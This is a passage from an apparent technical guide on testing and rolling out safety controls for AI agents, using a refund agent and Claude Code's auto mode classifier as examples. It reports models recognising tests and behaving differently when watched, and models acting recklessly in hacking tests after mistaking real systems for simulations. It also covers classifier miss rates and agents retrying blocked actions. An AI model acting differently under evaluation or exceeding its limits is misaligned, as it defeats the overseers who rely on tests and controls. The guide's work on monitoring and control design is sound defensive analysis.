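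Developers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by having a second model search its reasoning for remarks about it. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which roughly 9% of transcripts contained such remarks. The true rate may be higher, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. The paper also discusses work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which training reduced covert behaviour but made models more aware of their situation. Part of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

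In any test where a live model decides what to do, the agent might recognize from the invented customers that it is in a sandbox. It might then propose fewer wrong refunds than it would in the shop, or accept a refusal more readily. It could also become more reckless, as the models may have done in Anthropic's hacking tests when they mistook real systems for simulated ones.

A control that runs alone on a stored call doesn't have this problem, because the agent makes no choices during the test. The refund limit only compares the stored amount, 48213, with 100, so the result doesn't depend on what any model believes. A classifier is itself a language model, but it can't tell a test from live use if the fixture gives it exactly the input it would receive in the shop. Placeholders such as `CUSTOMER_1` make the input different, so the test program should replace them with realistic invented names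 before it runs a classifier.

The team can build live tests from real conversations, with the personal details replaced, and check whether the agent behaves the same way in the sandbox as in the shop. If it proposes wrong refunds in 2% of real conversations but only 0.2% of comparable sandbox ones, the sandbox results understate its error rate, whether or not that is because the agent recognizes the tests. Similar rates would be reassuring, but the agent could still behave differently in rarer situations.

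### The case for fixtures

Even with these gaps, relying on live trials alone would be a mistake, because a live trial can easily miss a control that has stopped working. Suppose the agent confuses an order number with an amount once in 10,000 refunds, and an engineer accidentally disconnects the limit. A live trial of 500 refunds has only about a 5% chance of including that mistake, so about 19 out of 20 such trials would give no sign that the limit was disconnected. The shop would find out only when it paid a wrong refund, whereas the lamp fixture would fail the first time it ran after the limit was disconnected.

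Live trials also make it hard to tell what caused a difference. When Sankar and colleagues added explanations to the refusals, the largest model's success rate fell from 75.9% to 71.2%. Of the 43 tasks that succeeded only with the bare refusal, 35 failed in the explanation group without the agent ever receiving a refusal, so the explanations can't have caused those failures. Those runs had diverged earlier because of chance differences in what the model and the simulated customer said. A stored call keeps everything before the control the same, so if a fixed rule's verdict changes, the rule or its data must have changed.

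Fixtures for a fixed rule take almost no time or money to run, unlike 50 live continuations of a single refund. The team can also add fixtures after each failure. One more test case, with a specific criterion in the 21st field, could have exposed CrowdStrike's bug before it reached customers.

A team can sensibly run the fixtures after every code change, and the live tests whenever the model, prompt or refusal text changes. It can then match each claim it makes about the control to a test that supports it.

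| Test | What a pass supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Control alone on stored calls | This version gives the right verdict on these inputs | That the program runs the control on real calls and obeys it |
| Full replay | The code between boundaries handles the recorded answers correctly | That a control inside a stubbed boundary works |
| Cut-point replay | The stored call reaches the control, and the program obeys the verdict | That the agent behaves safely after the refusal, or that the control handles other inputs |
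| Live model in a sandbox | This model usually responds to refusals in an acceptable way in these scenarios | That it will do the same with real customers, or that another model will |
| Observe mode on real traffic | The control would block about this share of current actions | That the agent would cope with those blocks, or that the control rarely misses dangerous actions |

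## Deciding when the control may block real actions

After two weeks in observe mode, the shop may know that its refund limit would have blocked 3% of the refunds it owed. Staff should write down the error rates they will accept before they see this result, because afterward they will tend to accept whatever rate the test found.

### Writing the criteria first

Suppose a control misses 2 of 299 dangerous refunds, and nobody has set a limit on misses. People who want to launch will examine the two misses closely. They may argue that one refund was too odd to count and that the other was mislabelled, and they may be right about both. But nobody examines the 297 verdicts counted as correct as closely, even though some of those refunds may also be mislabelled, so all the corrections favour the control.

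Repeated attempts also make it more likely that an inadequate control will pass by chance. If a control that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing each test, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The team should therefore decide in advance how many attempts to allow and use new held-out fixtures for each one.

Huo and colleagues include acceptance criteria in the part of their checklist that comes before deployment. They recommend writing them as rates over many runs or as properties of trajectories. For the shop, suppose version 8 of the refund control blocks any refund above the price of the order. The criteria could look like this:

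| Criterion | What the shop requires before version 8 may block refunds |
|---|---|
| Required verdicts | "Block" for $90 and $48,213 on the $40 lamp, and for $101 on a $100 order. "Allow" for $40 on the lamp, $100 on a $100 order and $150 for the chair |
| Misses | None in 299 different overpayments from the held-out set, for an upper bound of 1% |
| False blocks | At most 23 in 7,000 owed refunds in observe mode, which keeps the top of the 95% interval below 0.5% |
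| Delay | 99% of checks finish within 50 milliseconds at twice the traffic of the busiest hour |
| Off switch | In the past month, two engineers have moved the control from enforce to observe within five minutes, with the usual login unavailable |
| Decision | Helen Marsh, head of payments, decides and signs |

The old $100 limit would fail on the required verdicts alone. Version 8 could pass and still allow a $40 refund that the customer never requested, so the signature should cover only overpayments.

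A limit on false blocks can rule out a control even if it catches many more bad actions. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) studied an AI code reviewer given an extra instruction to look for behaviour the visible tests didn't cover. Over eight readings, the number of defects it caught rose from 33 of 110 to 67. But it rejected 23.6% of correct code in a single reading, and it exceeded the study's limit on false positives in all eight.

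The criteria also need to specify the number of cases. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) set its false-alarm limits for 30 correct patches (proposed code changes) but applied them to 35, and acknowledges that this made them slightly more lenient as percentages. If the shop required the control to allow at least 27 owed refunds, the same increase in cases would lower the required share from 90% to 77%. A limit of 3 blocked refunds would instead become stricter as the set grew.

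Naming one person to approve the launch prevents it from going ahead just because everyone assumed someone else had approved it. Soldani lists six questions for organisations that adopt coding agents. The first is which permission mode each group of users should get and who may change it, and the last is who is accountable when an agent acts. In the shop, the manager who hears the complaints about blocked refunds shouldn't be the person who approves the launch, for the same reason that they shouldn't control the flag alone.

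### The break-even point

The false-block limit of 0.5% looks arbitrary, but the shop can work out a reasonable limit from the cost of each kind of error. The calculation uses five quantities:

- *p* is the share of proposed actions that are dangerous
- *d* is the share of dangerous actions that the control catches
- *H* is the average cost of one harm
- *f* is the false-block rate
- *C* is the average cost of one false block.

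An action is dangerous with probability *p*, and the control then catches it with probability *d*. Enforcement therefore saves *p* × *d* × *H* per action on average. The action is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and the control then blocks it with probability *f*, so false blocks cost (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C* per action. Enforcement pays when the saving is larger:

```
p × d × H  >  (1 − p) × f × C

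or, after dividing both sides by p × d × C:

H / C  >  (1 − p) × f / (p × d)
```

The right-hand side of the second line is the number of false blocks for each correct block. For auto mode, Anthropic's March tests give *d* = 0.83 and *f* = 0.004. If 1 action in 10,000 is dangerous, there are 0.9999 × 0.004 / (0.0001 × 0.83), or about 48, false blocks for each correct one. Enforcement is then worthwhile if the average harm is worse than about 48 false blocks. If a false block wastes 50 cents of a developer's time, that threshold is about $24, and deleting someone's unsaved work easily costs that much.

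The result depends heavily on the assumption that 1 in 10,000 actions is dangerous. At 1 in 1,000, blocking breaks even if one harm is as bad as about 5 false blocks, and at 1 in 100,000, if it is as bad as about 480. Uncertainty about the miss rate matters much less, because the break-even only ranges from about 44 to 57 false blocks across the 95% interval for the 52 overeager actions. A team with limited time should therefore estimate how often dangerous actions occur before refining the miss rate.

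All three rates should come from the same kind of traffic. In AmPermBench, the test with many ambiguous requests, auto mode's classifier stopped 27 unsafe actions and blocked 22 safe ones, which is less than one false block per correct block. Combining that test's error rates with a *p* of 1 in 10,000 would raise the break-even to about 10,700 false blocks per correct block. That figure would be misleading, because such ambiguous requests would probably lead to far more than one dangerous action in 10,000.

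In the shop's sample of 1,000 refunds, the $100 limit blocked 12 wrong refunds and 30 owed ones, so enforcing it breaks even when a wrong refund costs 2.5 times as much as blocking an owed one. If blocking an owed refund costs $6 of a clerk's time, enforcing the limit saves money when the wrong refunds it stops would have cost more than $15 each on average.

The shop pays for checks in observe mode too, so the cost of running the control matters only when the alternative is to turn it off. At one cent per check, with *p* = 1/10,000 and *d* = 0.83, a classifier costs about $120 in checks for every dangerous action it catches, five times the $24 from false blocks.

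### Rare disasters and users who switch the control off

The formula uses an average harm, which a small sample can badly underestimate. Suppose that out of every 1,000 dangerous actions, 999 cost $100 each and one costs $1 million. The average is about $1,100. But a team that estimates it from 52 past incidents has a 95% chance of seeing only $100 losses, in which case its estimate would be one-eleventh of the true average.

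Averages also don't distinguish a loss the shop can absorb from one that closes it. Ten thousand losses of $100 cost as much as one loss of $1 million, but they arrive slowly enough for someone to notice and respond. For harms that an organisation couldn't survive, a fixed upper limit makes more sense than a break-even calculation, even if the limit blocks many harmless actions.

The formula also assumes that people leave the control on. The first stage of auto mode's classifier, used alone, would catch about 93% of overeager actions, compared with 83% for the two stages together, but it would block 8.5% of harmless calls. If more than about 11% of users turned it off in frustration, it would catch fewer overeager actions overall than the two stages together (0.934 × 0.89 = 0.83). This assumes that overeager actions are spread evenly among users and that nobody turns off the two-stage version.

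Some users turn off protections that interrupt them. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In June, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. The rule allowed any command for 5% of users, and it allowed a whole programming language, which is nearly as broad, for another 43%.

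Before enforcing the control for more people, a team can estimate this effect by counting how many people in the first group disable it or move their work to a tool it doesn't cover. Shop customers can't disable the refund limit, but clerks could start issuing refunds by hand without checking them.

### Observe first or enforce first

Observing first works best when harms are small or reversible and the team can't predict the false-block rate. Suppose the shop builds a classifier that decides whether a customer asked for a refund, and applies it to refunds of up to $100. Real customers phrase requests in ways that no fixture contains, so the classifier might refuse many legitimate requests. The team would discover this during two weeks of observation, before any customer was refused. In the meantime, the shop would lose only what it already loses on small unrequested refunds.

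Enforcing first works best when a harm is irreversible and a false block costs little. Suppose the agent enters an order number as the refund amount once in 10,000 refunds, and the shop can't recover the money. At 500 refunds a day, two weeks of observation would cover 7,000 refunds. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 50%, and the expected loss is about $34,000 if each one costs as much as the lamp refund. Enforcing the $100 limit for those two weeks would send roughly 210 refunds to a clerk, at a cost of about $1,260. Although the limit is crude, the shop would be unwise to wait for better data before using it.

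The shop should set a review date for either policy. Without one, a control can stay in observe mode for months because nobody wants to be responsible for the first blocked customer. A strict control can stay strict because staff see the harm it prevents less clearly than the risk of relaxing it. When the shop enforces first, it should also record the clerk's decision on every held refund to learn which kinds the agent could safely pay alone.

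GitHub's four steps for agent workflows follow the enforce-first policy. The agent can only write reports at first and gets permission to change the live system last. GitHub recommends promoting the same workflow that the team evaluated, since the evidence would no longer apply to a modified one. A control that observes first does the opposite, starting with no power over real actions and gaining it in steps.

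### Different rules for different actions

One agent can take actions with very different risks, so the shop doesn't have to choose a single policy for all of them.

| Agent's action | Cost of a mistake | Cost of a false block | Starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label a conversation "delivery" or "returns" | Staff change the label | A minute of a clerk's time | No control |
| Refund up to $100 | At most $100 | An annoyed customer | Observe |
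| Refund above $100 | Possibly thousands, often lost for good | A short wait for a clerk | Enforce, with a clerk's approval |
| Delete a customer's account | Permanent loss of data | A day's wait | Enforce, with a clerk's approval |
| Send payment details to an outside address | Fraud against many customers | Almost none, since customers rarely need it | Always refuse |

Anthropic takes a similar approach in Claude Duet, an agent app for professionals and small businesses that it released as a preview in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app*, the agent needs the user's approval for sensitive actions. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Duet reads and drafts on its own, but shows the user the action and waits for approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes something. It also reports that Duet doesn't trade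 securities or move money between accounts even if the user approves, and that the same classifier that protects Claude Code also checks Duet's actions.

Refusing an action even after someone approves it makes sense if that person might not notice the danger. It also protects against an attacker who has persuaded the user to agree.

### Comparing the control with human approval

Whether auto mode's 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on what it would replace. In March, Anthropic's engineers recommended auto mode for people who would otherwise skip all permission checks, and for tasks where careful approval takes more effort than the extra safety is worth.

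In Anthropic's later study, the 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89% (937) of the same commands. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the evaluation was about permission prompts.

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

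| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 |

Adding this kind of human review to auto mode for every command would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 13.6% of all commands, so people and the classifier probably found some of the same commands hard to recognise.

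The study has several weaknesses as a basis for a decision. Anthropic paid for it and sells the product that did better. The testers worked in an artificial environment. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas many real mistakes look like ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't state how many different commands it used, so the 89% may be based on only a few examples. The published results also omit how many harmless commands the testers and auto mode refused, which matters because a reviewer could have scored 100% by refusing everything.

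Willison accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Similarly, the shop could give the refund agent a payment account with a daily limit, which would cap the loss from any mistake that both the control and the clerk missed.

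Anthropic's review of real sessions from May and June avoids the artificial setting, but it covered only sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged and a model had graded for harm and permission. All came from accounts that allow Anthropic to use their data. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. The rate was higher with manual approval at every severity level Anthropic tested.

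These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs across all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with 63 sessions with serious harm in each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including every harmful one, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes. Anthropic doesn't report how often its systems flag sessions in each mode.

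Users also chose their own mode. Anyone who followed Anthropic's advice kept manual approval for high-stakes infrastructure, where a mistake is more likely to count as serious. That would raise the figure for manual approval even if people reviewed such actions well. But careful developers may have preferred manual approval, which would lower the figure. Only random assignment could separate the effect of the mode from the effect of who used it and for what.

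A team that wants to replace human approval should measure how well its own reviewers catch errors. The shop could add known overpayments to the clerks' queue, with payment disabled, and count how many the clerks refuse. It should tell the clerks that such tests happen, but not when.

The shop can use that number to adapt the break-even. Let *r* be the share of dangerous actions that reviewers stop and *R* the cost of one review. If the reviewers catch more than the control and false blocks are about equal, replacing the reviewers with the control saves *R* per action and loses *p* × (*r* − *d*) × *H*. For a careful developer who catches 95% of dangerous commands and spends five seconds on each prompt, at $60 an hour, one review costs about 8 cents. With *p* = 1/10,000 and *d* = 0.83, that review is worth keeping only if the average harm exceeds about $7,000. If the developer catches 13.6%,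 the control catches more and also saves the review time. This supports automatic review for routine work and careful human review for live infrastructure, which Anthropic also recommends.

### Stages, stop rules and rollback

Once version 8 passes its fixtures, the shop can widen its use in stages. Refunds over the old $100 limit still go to a clerk wherever version 8 isn't yet enforced.

| Stage | Start when | Move on when | Stop when |
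|---|---|---|---|
| Observe for all customers | The fixture results, delay and off switch meet the criteria | The control makes at most 23 false blocks in 7,000 owed refunds | Checks slow refunds down or overload the machines |
| Enforce for 5% of customers | Helen Marsh signs | Two weeks pass without a stop, and staff have read every conversation with a block | The control makes 3 false blocks within 100 refunds, or an overpayment goes through |
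| Enforce for 25%, then 50% | The previous stage ends without a stop | Two more weeks pass at each share, and blocked customers still get the refunds they are owed | As above, or unresolved conversations rise by more than 1 percentage point |
| Enforce for everyone | Helen Marsh signs again | The control stays at this stage, with a monthly test of the off switch | As above |

The 5% stage is too small to measure a low false-block rate. It covers about 25 refunds a day, so a control that wrongly blocks 0.3% of them would make about one false block every two weeks. The stage can still reveal serious faults. In 100 refunds, a control with a false-block rate of 0.3% has only a 0.4% chance of making three or more false blocks, while one with a rate of 5% has an 88% chance. The rule would therefore usually stop a badly broken version within four days and rarely stop a good one.

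The 5% stage also gives staff their first evidence of how the live agent and real customers respond to refusals, which observe mode can't provide. At 50%, the shop can compare two groups of about 3,500 refunds each. If about 5% of conversations normally end without a resolution, chance would produce a gap of more than 1 percentage point only about one time in twenty. The program assigns customers to the groups by a fixed formula unrelated to their behaviour, so this comparison avoids the self-selection that weakens Anthropic's review of sessions.

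Engineers should roll back differently for misses than for false blocks. If version 8 blocks too many owed refunds, they should return it to observe mode and let the old limit take over. If it allows an overpayment, staff should hold every refund in the enforced group for a clerk until they find the cause. Observe mode would make this problem worse because the control would no longer stop any refunds. The emergency instructions should describe both cases, because an engineer under pressure might otherwise switch to observe mode for either one.

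Version 8 should go back to its fixtures if:

- it allows an overpayment on real traffic
- it makes several false blocks of the same kind
- an engineer changes the rule, or the data it reads
- the shop adds a tool that can move money, or changes the refund tool's format
- staff discover that a fixture had the wrong label.

The team turns each new error into a fixture before it changes the rule. The changed rule becomes version 9 and starts again in observe mode. If version 8 is still better than having no control, it can stay enforced while version 9 logs its verdicts on the same refunds, and staff can read every case where their verdicts differ. If the agent's model or prompt changes, the team needs to run new live tests, and the control can stay enforced during them.

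### How Anthropic released auto mode

Anthropic widened auto mode in steps over about eight months of 2026.

| Date | Where auto mode applied |
|---|---|
| 24 March | Team-plan users who turned it on, as a research preview |
| 10 July | All Claude Code users who turned it on |
| 14 August | New sessions on Pro, Max and Team plans, unless someone had chosen another default |
| Late October | New sessions in most other Claude apps on those plans, as Anthropic announced on 22 October |
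| By 12 November | New interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, from version 2.1.283 |

Claude Code's auto mode was opt-in when it was first released. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* (2026) reported that an administrator had to approve it before a team could use it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) told developers to enable it with a command-line option, and still recommended isolated environments because the classifier could allow some risky actions. These conditions limited the damage an early fault could cause, but they also meant that the first users were people who wanted the feature, so their experience may not have been typical.

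By August, Anthropic had results from the tester study, the session review, and the attacks by Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs. On 7 August, it announced the new default and stopped charging users on the affected plans for the classifier, which removed one reason to turn it off. Hall (2026), in *PSA*, reported on 14 August that the new default had taken effect.

The standard of comparison had changed since March. In August, Anthropic mainly compared auto mode with how typical users approve prompts, not with careful approval. That is reasonable for a default, which mostly affects people who never chose a setting. But the new default didn't automatically switch users who had set Claude Code to bypass all checks, for whom auto mode was the clearest improvement. They might see a one-time question about switching, and could decline.

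Anthropic reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure tested. Its announcement doesn't mention any thresholds set beforehand, so readers can't tell which results would have stopped the release.

Anthropic moved more slowly where administrators are responsible for other people's work. In August, it kept auto mode optional for enterprise customers and those using Claude through cloud providers, to give administrators time to review the change. As of November, Claude Code still started in Manual mode for organisations that use its configuration for HIPAA, the US law on health data. Runs without a person present also started in Manual mode unless the developer chose another mode, and Claude Code refused any call in those runs that needed approval but didn't have it.

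Anthropic can also turn auto mode off from its own servers. New sessions then start in Manual mode, and once a session receives this setting, auto mode stays off until the session ends. People then review most actions again, so the rollback doesn't leave the agent's actions unchecked.

### Falling back within one session

Auto mode also has a stop rule for individual sessions. After three blocks in a row or twenty in total, it falls back to asking the user, and it resumes if the user approves the action. Users can't change either threshold. According to Anthropic's documentation, the total count lasts the whole session and resets only when the total limit itself triggers a fallback.

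Three blocks in a row almost never happen by chance. If the false-block rate is 0.4% and errors are independent, only about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 harmless checked calls would contain three in a row. When they do happen, either the agent is repeatedly trying something dangerous or the classifier is missing a fact about the user's systems. A person can often tell which, while another retry would probably be blocked too.

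The fallback relies on human attention, which Anthropic's study found lacking, especially late in long sessions. A user who has seen no prompts for an hour may pay more attention to the first one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. This could be because people pay closer attention to rarer questions, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

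Unattended runs need a different rule. In March, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached either threshold. Current versions refuse the action and let the agent continue. A mistaken block therefore no longer ends a long task, but a misbehaving agent gets more attempts. For refunds, ending the agent's access to the tool would be safer.

After three blocked refunds, the shop could move the conversation to a clerk and refuse any further refund the agent proposes in it. A clerk must make the decision rather than the customer, who would benefit from approving even a $48,213 refund.
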